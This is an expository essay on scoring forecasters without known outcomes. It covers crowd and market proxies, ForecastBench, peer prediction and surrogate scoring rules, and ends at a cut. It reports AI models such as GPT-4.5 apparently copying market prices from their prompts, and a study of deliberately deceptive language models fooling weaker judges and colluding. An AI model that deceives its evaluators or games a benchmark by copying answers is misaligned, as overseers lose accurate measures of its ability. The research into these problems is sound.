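Even scoring against real outcomes is an unreliable way to find the better of two forecasters with only 30 questions. Two separate sets of 30, both scored against outcomes, gave the same winner 71% of the time. If each set identifies the better forecaster with probability c, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so c is about 0.82. Scoring against the crowd gave the same winner as scoring against outcomes 65% of the time, which implies that crowd scoring identified the better forecaster about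 73% of the time.

Witkowski and colleagues describe this as around 89% of what real outcomes achieve. But a coin toss would pick the better forecaster half the time, and measured from that 50% baseline, the crowd gave about 72% of the advantage that outcomes did. With four or fewer questions, the crowd did slightly better than outcomes, as expected from its lower noise. With more questions, it improved more slowly than outcomes did, which suggests that its errors did not quite cancel out.

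In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho studied less practised forecasters. They recruited 406 people online and asked them about the economy, politics and COVID-19 in five rounds around the US election of November 2020. Most of the analysis covers the 175 people who took part in every round.

Their main measure was the expected Brier score a forecaster would get if the crowd's probabilities were correct. For a yes-or-no question where the forecaster gives probability f and the crowd gives c, this is (f − c)² + c(1 − c). The second term doesn't depend on the forecaster, so the measure ranks people who answer the same questions by their squared distance from the crowd.

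Expected and actual Brier scores correlated at 0.56 for single forecasts and 0.66 for forecasters' averages. Expected scores on one set of questions predicted actual scores on another set almost as well as actual scores on the first set did. In each round, the forecaster with the best expected score so far was about as accurate as the average of a much larger group.

The same person ranked first every time, so that last result could have been luck. To check, Himmelstein and colleagues drew forecasters at random from the top 50. Most of the benefit came from avoiding people who made large errors, and averaging the top forecasters was no better than averaging a larger random group. So distance from the crowd seems a good way to screen out careless forecasters. It is less useful for ranking the best ones, whose disagreements with the crowd may well be justified.

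In both studies, the researchers calculated the crowd scores afterwards. Neither study tested what forecasters do when they know their pay or rank depends on their distance from the crowd.

### The cost of being right when the crowd is wrong

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.30 but expects the crowd to say 0.20. The crowd's expected average then differs from the forecaster's p, so the condition fails and the forecaster scores best by reporting 0.20. The table shows the expected penalties if the crowd does say 0.20.

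| Report | Scored against the crowd | Scored against the outcome, if the forecaster is right | Scored against the outcome, if the crowd is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (copy) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 (dissent) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

An outcome-based score rewards whoever is right, but a crowd-based score penalises dissent by the same amount whether it is correct or mistaken, so it can't identify people who know something the crowd doesn't. Surrogate scoring rules, a later design, are meant to correct a score for errors in the reference answer.

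Witkowski and colleagues accepted that an average of forecasts will be slightly biased in practice, but thought it perhaps unlikely that forecasters would know how. That is plausible when the crowd's forecast is hidden. When it is a public market price, anyone who disagrees with it knows whether they think it is too high or too low, and copying it takes no effort. If the crowd consists of people scored by the same rule, they may also converge on an uninformative answer.

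A market can be right on average and still fail the condition. Suppose half of a set of events have a probability of 0.1 and half have 0.3, but traders can't tell them apart, so every price is 0.2. On average, one event in five happens, which matches the prices. If forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the price, a forecaster who can tell the events apart and reports their true probabilities is penalized 0.01 on every question, while a forecaster who copies the price is not penalized. If forecasts are scored against outcomes instead, the first forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.16.

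Large studies of market accuracy therefore show less than they seem to. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Even a perfect match would not rule out the example above.

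Disagreeing with the market price turned out well in one 2026 US Senate race. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), they gave the Democrat in Iowa a 52% chance the day before the election, while the price on the betting site Polymarket was 43%. The Democrat won. Scored against the price, the superforecasters would have received a penalty of 0.0081, and someone who copied the price would have received none. Scored against the result, the superforecasters' penalty was 0.23, and the copier's would have been 0.32. A single win can't establish that 52% was closer to the true probability. Over 16 races, the company reported average penalties of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, but it chose the comparison,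 and polling errors tend to affect many races at once.

The date of the price also matters. A week before the election, superforecasters gave the Democrat in Kansas a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 38%. By the day before, Polymarket had risen to 53%. Scoring the superforecasters' 52% against the earlier price would have given them a penalty of 0.0196. Scoring it against the later price would have reduced their penalty to 0.0001, while a forecaster who had copied the 38% price would have received a penalty of 0.0225.

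Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is 0.30, the market price is 0.20, and they expect the price to close a fraction k of the gap before the organiser reads it. Their best report is 0.20 + 0.10k. If the organiser uses tomorrow's price, k is usually close to zero and the best report is close to the current price. If the organiser waits until most of the relevant news is out, k approaches 1 and reporting 0.30 is nearly optimal, but the score arrives much later. Some proposed markets settle entirely on later prices, without ever observing the outcome.

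### How ForecastBench uses market prices

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, has used prices both to score forecasts and to inform the forecasters. Its "dataset" questions are about published statistics, for example whether an interest rate will rise. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus.

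In the original scoring for *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts on resolved market questions against the outcome. Until a question resolved, they scored forecasts on it each night by squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. They argued that this was a good estimate because crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) give the same rule in a set of conference slides, also titled *ForecastBench*.

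Ten days before forecasts are due, the organisers create each set of questions and record the crowd's forecast. They put this "freeze value" in some of the AI models' prompts. Outside teams can download the questions only on the day forecasts are due, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* lets them give their systems any information they choose, which could include the latest price.

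For unresolved questions, the organisers scored forecasts against a later price from the same market, so a system could do well by repeating the earlier price and would usually lose points for a justified disagreement. Forecasts on resolved questions are scored against what happened, so a system can gain points by correctly disagreeing with the market. But a system that has seen the price can still score well without any forecasting ability, because prices are usually accurate.

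Whether copying the market price counts as gaming depends on the organiser's goal. A copied price is a good answer if the organiser only wants accurate probabilities, but it is worthless for measuring a system's own judgement or learning something the market doesn't already know.

In the 2024 results, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same instructions, had an average Brier score on market questions of 0.107 when it saw the freeze value and 0.133 when it didn't. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 either way. Some of the improvement on market questions came from better predictions of events, and some may have come from better predictions of the market. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.074.

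### GPT-4.5 and the price it was shown

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the AI models on market questions, although several newer models had joined the test. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap was half a percentage point. They concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying those prices.

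Copying is the most likely explanation for GPT-4.5's close agreement with market prices, since the organisers know it saw them. But close agreement alone doesn't prove copying, because two forecasters who read the same news should often reach similar answers. Also, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecast will be close to the market's.

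Bastani and colleagues pointed out that copying the price wasn't the best strategy, because it was ten days old and a model could have looked up a newer one. They now publish a separate "baseline" ranking for models that get neither the price nor any tools. On market questions, the best models' scores improved by 0.036 a year without the price, compared with 0.015 with it. This separation will become harder to maintain as models get better at searching for information themselves. A platform can hide its own crowd's forecast, as Metaculus does at first, but it can't hide prices on other sites.

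### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were compatible with no difference or with a modest difference in either direction.

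The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical adjustments between different sets of questions. Many confidence intervals also overlapped substantially, and the institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Later summaries were less careful. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), for example, cited the result among evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance".

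Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that improving AI systems were being compared with a two-year-old measure of human performance. It also said that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just collecting market prices. The company has an interest in the answer because AI forecasts compete with what it sells. It also said the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", but Karger and colleagues reported that roughly halfway through the nine-day exercise, the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

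Good Judgment's best evidence was a test by the *Financial Times* on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment added that its own forecasters had put a September 2025 cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 100% forecast gets the best possible score whenever the event happens, even if it was only very likely.

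A newer comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) supports the idea that the gap is now small. Ten professional forecasters for Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. Four of the professionals individually beat every AI system. This comparison doesn't depend on human forecasts from 2024, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the AI systems looked at prices elsewhere.

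### What pure copying would score

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, calculates how a forecaster would do on ForecastBench's market questions by submitting only the market price. It covers only resolved questions, so it concerns the second problem, the advantage of having seen the price.

For each resolved question, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's own squared error. This adjusts for difficulty, and a forecaster who submitted that price every time would score exactly zero. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest, because they can't affect the amount subtracted.

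The leaderboard adds the market's average error back and converts the result to a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and perfect foresight gets 100. On the day Dominus did the calculation, the market's average error was 0.0769, so copying the due-date price would score

(1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3.

The freeze value is ten days older, and its average error was about 0.0076 larger. Copying it would score 70.9.

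| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The organisers' own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The organisers' own AI models, with the freeze value | 68.1 |
| Pure copying of the freeze value | 70.9 |
| Pure copying of the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The organisers' own models scored about 16 points higher when they saw the price, but they would have done even better by repeating it unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the freeze value. The superforecasters and Cassi's system both scored several points higher than that, so copying alone can't explain either result.

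Dominus found that the superforecasters, like the models, had received the freeze values, and that some of their written explanations referred to these prices. Good Judgment's complaint about market prices therefore applies to the human scores too.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because of its high score on the same leaderboard.

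Dominus describes all 527 entries as losing to or failing to beat the price they were "handed". But the prompts contained the older freeze value, while the test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the due-date price. The difference of 0.0076 is nearly half of the superforecasters' 0.0173 margin over the market. Some other entries might pass a test against the freeze value, which would be easier to beat.

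Comparing index scores from different dates can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts. Their margin over the market had barely changed, but the index includes the market's own average error, which had risen as harder questions resolved.

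*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the index and described it as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that it isn't. On a single question, the index is the probability given to the right answer, as a percentage, which rewards false certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and said the ranking was unaffected. The leaderboard averages the Brier scores before converting them, which leaves everyone in the same order.

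None of these figures can show how a system made its forecasts. In some of the highest-ranked anonymous entries, up to 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the due-date price, but the teams have not published what information their systems had. The organisers could learn more by giving one system several different prices for the same question and measuring how much its forecast changes. If raising the price from 0.3 to 0.5 raised the forecast by 0.19, the system would be doing little more than copying the price. Some change would be reasonable, since a price is evidence. The experiment would not work on a system that looks up the real price.

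## Paying people for how their reports relate to other people's reports

Most traders behind a market price have a reason to be accurate that doesn't depend on the scorer, usually the money they will make if they are right. But a scorer often has only the answers of the people being paid, as a journal editor with two reviewers does.

Suppose two raters read a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each forms a private impression that is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Nobody will ever check the paper's true quality. Both raters are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so if they report honestly, they agree 68% of the time.

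### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays people when their answers match. Its best-known use is the ESP Game of 2004, in which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish showed two strangers the same image and rewarded them for typing the same label. The game chose partners at random and banned some words to make collusion harder.

Honesty is an equilibrium in the example. If the other rater is honest, a rater who thinks the paper is good expects to match 68% of the time by saying "good" and 32% of the time by saying "bad". But two raters who always say "good" match 100% of the time without reading the paper. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because their reports carry no information about the paper.

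Paying for agreement can also discourage honesty among people who aren't trying to collude. Suppose nine papers in ten are good. A rater with a bad impression of a paper still thinks there is a 69% chance that it is good and a 62% chance that the other rater will say "good". The rater is therefore more likely to match by saying "good" than by reporting the bad impression. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because few partners would know the species.

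Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, called it a paradox that simple games like this had worked so well in practice when theory seemed to require more elaborate rules. This may be partly because labeling images requires only common knowledge, which is the most that output agreement can elicit. But reviewers are usually valuable because they notice things that others would miss.

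### Scoring the prediction behind a report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a fix that gave peer prediction its name. The scorer treats each report as a forecast of what the other rater will say, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. When nine papers in ten are good, an honest rater should expect the other to say "good" with probability 0.78 after a good impression and 0.62 after a bad one. The scorer therefore converts a report of "good" into a forecast of 0.78 and a report of "bad" into one of 0.62.

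A rater with a bad impression believes the true figure is 0.62. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.237 for reporting "bad" and 0.265 for reporting "good". The rater now does better by reporting honestly, even though the other rater will probably say "good". Raters report only their impressions, and the scorer does the calculations.

The payments can also be made large enough to compensate people for their effort. In the original example, where good and bad papers are equally common, reading the paper raises the chance of a match from 50% to 68%. If reading takes $20 worth of time, the payment for a match must be at least $20/0.18, or about $111, higher than the payment for a mismatch.

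The method assumes that raters agree on how common good papers are and how reliable impressions are, and that the scorer knows both figures. If the scorer wrongly thinks that only half of all papers are good, the scorer will convert a report of "good" into a forecast of 0.68 that another rater will say "good", and a report of "bad" into a forecast of 0.32. A rater who believes the chance is 0.62 then does better by saying "good", so the original problem returns.

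Uninformative equilibria remain even when the scorer has the right figures. If good and bad papers are equally common, two raters who always say "good" each get a penalty of (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10, while honest raters average 0.22. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes this as a general problem with early peer prediction, where uninformative reports could earn more than honest ones.

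Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings found in 2009 that a scorer with at least four raters can discourage unanimity by paying the most to a rater who agrees with most but not all of the others. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) instead leaves the uninformative equilibria in place and adjusts the payments so that honesty pays more.

### What players did in the laboratory

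*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people find these equilibria. Nearly 2,000 people recruited online played a game about Halloween. One type of house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, while the other gives out M&M's 70% of the time. A group visits one house, chosen at random, and each player secretly receives one sweet. Each player then tells a clown which kind they got, and the clown pays them according to everyone's claims. The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could see a summary of earlier claims but could not talk to each other.

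| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same sweet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and M&M's pay most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Matching pays the same for both sweets | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Anyone can gain by breaking unanimity | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty; 20% of players were honest throughout |
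| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty; 16% of players were honest throughout |
| Flat payment of $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

The players were good at finding profitable agreements. When both sweets paid the same, they tended to settle on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some said in an exit survey that they had done this deliberately. The third and fourth rules largely prevented such agreements but didn't make people honest. Many players seemed to choose almost at random under the third rule, perhaps because they couldn't work out what it rewarded.

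The set-up favoured flat pay. Telling the truth about a sweet takes no effort, whereas reviewing a paper may take a day. The players also had many rounds with the same partners to learn to coordinate, except those on flat pay, who played alone. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* also mentions another study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem.

Payments based on other people's answers can do better when information takes work to get. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee on peer betting, in which people bet on how many others will choose an answer. Participants had to guess which of two boxes was correct, and could first do an unpaid task to draw a marble from the correct box. Those paid by peer betting did more of these tasks than those on flat pay, but fewer than those who bet on the correct answer itself. Doing more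 tasks was associated with more accurate guesses.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Miller and colleagues' method fails when the scorer doesn't know what the raters expected beforehand. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, gets this information from the raters. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k then scores

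log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The person's own prediction for answer j is yⱼ, and α is a positive number that sets the weight on predictions. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

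The first part rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. Suppose a large crowd reads the paper from the original example. Raters with a good impression predict that 68% of the crowd will say "good", while raters with a bad impression predict 32%. A rater with a good impression should therefore think that the crowd is underestimating how many people will say "good".

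If the paper is good, 80% of raters say "good", while the geometric mean of their predictions for that share is about 58.5%. Reporting "good" then scores ln(0.80/0.585) = 0.313, and reporting "bad" scores −0.621. If the paper is bad, the two scores swap. A rater with a good impression thinks the paper is good with probability 0.8, so their expected score is 0.13 for saying "good" and −0.43 for saying "bad".

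A minority answer can get the highest score. Suppose reviewers are lenient and call 90% of good papers good, but also 60% of bad ones. When a paper is bad, only 40% of reviewers say so. But no honest reviewer would have predicted more than 34%, so "bad" is more common than expected and gets the higher score. Researchers have used this to find the correct answer when most people are wrong.

Prelec's method still assumes that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen. Lehmann notes that data from related studies often contradict this assumption, and that no truth serum study has reported checking it. The original version also needs many respondents, although later versions work with two or three.

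Bad equilibria also remain. When α = 1, the scores add up to zero across the crowd, so honest raters average zero. Raters also get zero if they all say "good" and all predict that everyone will. A smaller α gives honest raters a positive average in this example, but they would earn the same if they all reversed their answers and predictions, and the scorer could not detect the reversal from the reports alone.

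### A survey about research misconduct

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that honest answers, as judged by the scoring method, would increase a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. In this group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the control group, and 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the control group.

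The higher figures are probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to misconduct. But the survey can't show that the formula itself caused the difference. Respondents may have admitted more because they believed dishonesty would cost their charity money, and that belief might have had the same effect with any other formula, or with none.

Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that most tests of the truth serum are really tests of it. The method seems to work. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. Hypothetical answers fell to 47% when people were told that honesty would maximise their score. The same kind of claim closed less of the gap in a study by Barrage and Lee, where 40% voted for a real donation, 81% for a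 hypothetical one, and 66% for a hypothetical one after hearing the claim.

Relying on such a claim is an ethical problem, because honesty maximises the score only if other people are honest and the method's other assumptions hold. The claim may also stop working once people learn this. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is better evidence for the formula, because participants saw only their running scores and were not told that honesty paid. They had to say which names they recognised on a list that included invented ones, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on.

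### Comparing agreement across different papers

When raters judge several papers, the scorer can tell informative agreement from empty agreement. Two raters who have read the papers should agree more often about the same paper than about two different papers. Raters who always say "good" agree equally often in both cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 to pay people for the difference:

score = agreement on the same paper − agreement on different papers.

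In the example, two honest raters agree on the same paper 68% of the time. One rater's answer on one paper matches the other's answer on a different paper 50% of the time, so honest raters score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Raters who both give the same fixed answer for every paper score 1 − 1 = 0, and raters who toss coins score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 on average. The scorer doesn't need to know how common good papers are, and the raters don't have to predict anything.

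Correlated agreement, a later version, handles questions with more than two answers. It counts two different answers as agreeing if two people give that pair of answers more often when judging the same item than when judging separate items. On a four-point scale, for example, "accept" and "weak accept" might count as agreement. The scorer must know or estimate which pairs of answers meet this condition.

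These methods assume that the papers come from a common pool, that raters treat them all alike, and that raters' impressions are related only through the papers. Raters who both reverse their answers still score 0.18. Raters who agree to judge every paper by something visible at a glance, such as its length, can score as much as 0.50, which is a reason to check some papers directly. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes examined coordination on such low-information signals in simulations based on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course provider.

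The reward for honesty also shrinks when most papers are of similar quality. If nine in ten are good, two honest raters still give the same paper matching ratings 68% of the time, but their ratings of different papers now match 61.5% of the time. Their average score falls from 0.18 to about 0.065, although their reviews are just as accurate.

### When a good average is not enough

All of these results concern average scores. A rater who receives a fixed sum per point has reason to care about the average, but many employers pay a bonus above some threshold, and teachers convert scores into letter grades. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) showed that honesty may no longer be the best strategy under such schemes.

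Suppose each rater judges two papers and the scorer applies the subtraction rule to both. The score is 1 if the raters both call the same paper good and the other one bad, −1 if they separate the papers in opposite ways, and 0 otherwise. Honest raters score 1 about 23% of the time and −1 about 5% of the time, which gives the usual average of 0.18. Someone who always says "good" always scores 0. An employer who dismisses anyone with a negative score would therefore dismiss about 5% of honest raters and nobody who always says "good".

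Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger property, stochastically dominant truthfulness. A scoring method has this property if, when the other rater is honest, honesty gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. Anyone who prefers a higher score then has a reason to be honest, whatever their attitude to risk. They found that none of the existing methods they examined had this property without strong assumptions.

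The scorer can use a lottery, converting each score s into a (s + 1)/2 chance of winning a fixed prize. An honest rater then wins 59% of the time, compared with 50% for one who always gives the same report. But the lottery adds noise. If raters judge 100 papers under output agreement, replacing the score with a single lottery makes the payment ten times less responsive to effort, relative to its random variation. Holding a separate lottery for each small batch of papers recovers some of that responsiveness.

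Zhang and colleagues also proposed enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many times each answer may appear. Suppose raters judge ten papers and the quota is five "good" and five "bad". If a rater says "good" eight times, the scorer changes three of those answers at random to "bad", then pays the rater for agreeing with a partner. A rater who always says "good" will have five answers changed and match an honest partner half the time. An honest rater will usually have one or two changed and match about 64% of the time.

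With two possible answers, enforced agreement has the stronger property as long as one rater having a given impression makes the other more likely to have it too. With more than two answers, the property is no longer guaranteed. In simulations based on real labelling data, enforced agreement combined with a threshold bonus needed a smaller budget than the other methods tested to get the same effort.

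### How many papers each rater needs

Scorers would like to use as few papers as possible, since reading them takes the most work. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) works out the minimum number for payment rules that meet two conditions. The average payment must be zero when two raters' reports are unrelated, and neither rater can gain by distorting their reports, however the raters' impressions are related. The subtraction rule fails the second condition because it would pay people to lie if their impressions tended to disagree.

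They proved that with three or fewer papers, the only such rule always pays zero on average. With four or five papers and two possible answers, exactly one useful rule exists, apart from changes of scale. It pays according to determinant mutual information, a measure Yuqing Kong had introduced earlier. With six papers, other rules become possible.

The determinant comes from the table of how often each pair of answers occurs. In the example, both raters say "good" with probability 0.34 and both say "bad" with probability 0.34, while each kind of disagreement has probability 0.16. The determinant is

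0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09.

Any distortion by one rater multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. Always saying "good" multiplies it by 0, and flipping one answer in ten at random multiplies it by 0.8. The payment depends on the determinant's square, so no distortion can raise the payment. Reversing every answer multiplies the determinant by −1 and leaves the payment unchanged.

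Four papers are enough because the scorer can split them into two pairs, give each pair the score of 1, 0 or −1 described earlier, and multiply the two scores. The average product is proportional to the squared determinant. But a single payment reveals very little about a rater, because honest raters would get 0 about 92% of the time, 1 about 6% of the time and −1 about 2% of the time. Aznag and colleagues derived the least noisy version for any fixed number of four or more papers. They also found a different rule that needs fewer than three papers on average, but the number varies and is sometimes much larger.

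### Peer prediction among language models

AI developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. If the judge is weaker, the model it is judging may be able to fool it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a form of peer prediction that never asks a judge whether an answer is right. It gives models three roles. The source is the model being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading the source's. The source scores

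log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

A source therefore scores well if its answer helps the expert predict other models' answers. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one receives the average of its scores.

Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models share the same prior beliefs and the experts report accurate probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts from the same population.

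Without the condition on the experts, uninformative raters can outscore honest ones. Suppose every rater always says "good". If an expert's predictions account for this, it gives "good" a probability of 1 in advance, and every rater scores 0. If its predictions still assume honest reports, it raises the probability of "good" from 0.50 to 0.68 each time, and every rater scores 0.31, while honest raters would average only 0.07. In the experiments, the experts were ordinary models not trained to anticipate participants' behavior.

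In the main training test, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and wasn't given the correct answers. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters instead worked less well.

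Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the expert was 100 times smaller than the participants. They suggest that a strong expert can work out the target's answer by itself, so reading the source changes little, while a weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer lowers the source's score more. Most of the deceptive models had been told to deceive, but the pattern also held for one that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

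Results on single questions were less reliable. The honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participants. A method that resists deception may also fail to identify correct answers. With an expert of half a billion parameters, peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for a judge of the same size. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no measure tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation.

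The method also worked much better in some subjects than others. Across topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. If so, the method is weakest on contested questions, where a scorer is least likely to have an answer key.

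Deceptive models can also outnumber honest ones. In a test with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better than them. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better than two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. A copy that switched to deception on its own generally lowered its score with that smaller expert, so honesty could be each model's highest-scoring strategy even where the ranking was unreliable. This gives limited protection to a developer whose models were all trained similarly, since they may all learn to deceive in the same way.

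## Correcting for errors in the reference answer

Most peer prediction methods reward a statistical link between people's reports, so their scores do not directly measure a forecaster's accuracy. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) presents a method meant to recover the accuracy score itself. The method uses another forecaster's report as a stand-in for the outcome, estimates how often the stand-in is wrong, and adjusts the score so that the errors cancel on average. If its assumptions hold, a forecaster's expected score is the same as if the organiser knew the truth.

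### Making the errors cancel

Suppose the organiser has a label, "true" or "false", for each event. Let e1 be the chance that a true event is labelled "false", and e0 the chance that a false event is labelled "true". If e1 = 0.3 and e0 = 0.2, someone who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects it to be labelled "true" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the organiser applies the Brier score to the label, that person gets the best expected score by reporting 0.55 instead of 0.7.

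To restore honesty, the organiser replaces the ordinary score with two new ones, R(true) and R(false), and uses whichever matches the label. Write S(p,1) for the ordinary score of a report p when the event is true, and S(p,0) for its score when the event is false. The new scores must average to the ordinary score in both cases:

(1 − e1) R(true) + e1 R(false) = S(p,1)
e0 R(true) + (1 − e0) R(false) = S(p,0).

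Solving these two equations gives

R(true) = [(1 − e0) S(p,1) − e1 S(p,0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)
R(false) = [(1 − e1) S(p,0) − e0 S(p,1)] / (1 − e0 − e1).

Let S be minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. A report of 0.7 then has an ordinary score of −0.09 if the event is true and −0.49 if it is false. The new scores are

R(true) = [0.8 × (−0.09) − 0.3 × (−0.49)] / 0.5 = 0.15
R(false) = [0.7 × (−0.49) − 0.2 × (−0.09)] / 0.5 = −0.65.

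When the event is true, the label is right 70% of the time, and the average score is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × (−0.65) = −0.09. When the event is false, the label is right 80% of the time, and the average is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × (−0.65) = −0.49. These averages equal the scores the forecast would get against the true outcome. The same adjustment works for any strictly proper scoring rule. Proper proxy scoring rules require a crowd forecast that is right on average, but this adjustment works with a biased label as long as the organiser knows its error rates.

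The correction makes individual scores noisier. A score of 0.15 is higher than a perfect forecast could get under the ordinary rule. If the true probability is 0.7, the corrected score has a variance of 0.158, compared with 0.034 for a score based on the outcome. The organiser therefore needs almost five times as many questions for the same precision. If both error rates were 0.4, the organiser would need about thirty times as many. When e0 and e1 add up to 1, the label contains no information about the event, and the formula divides by zero.

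### Estimating the error rates without the truth

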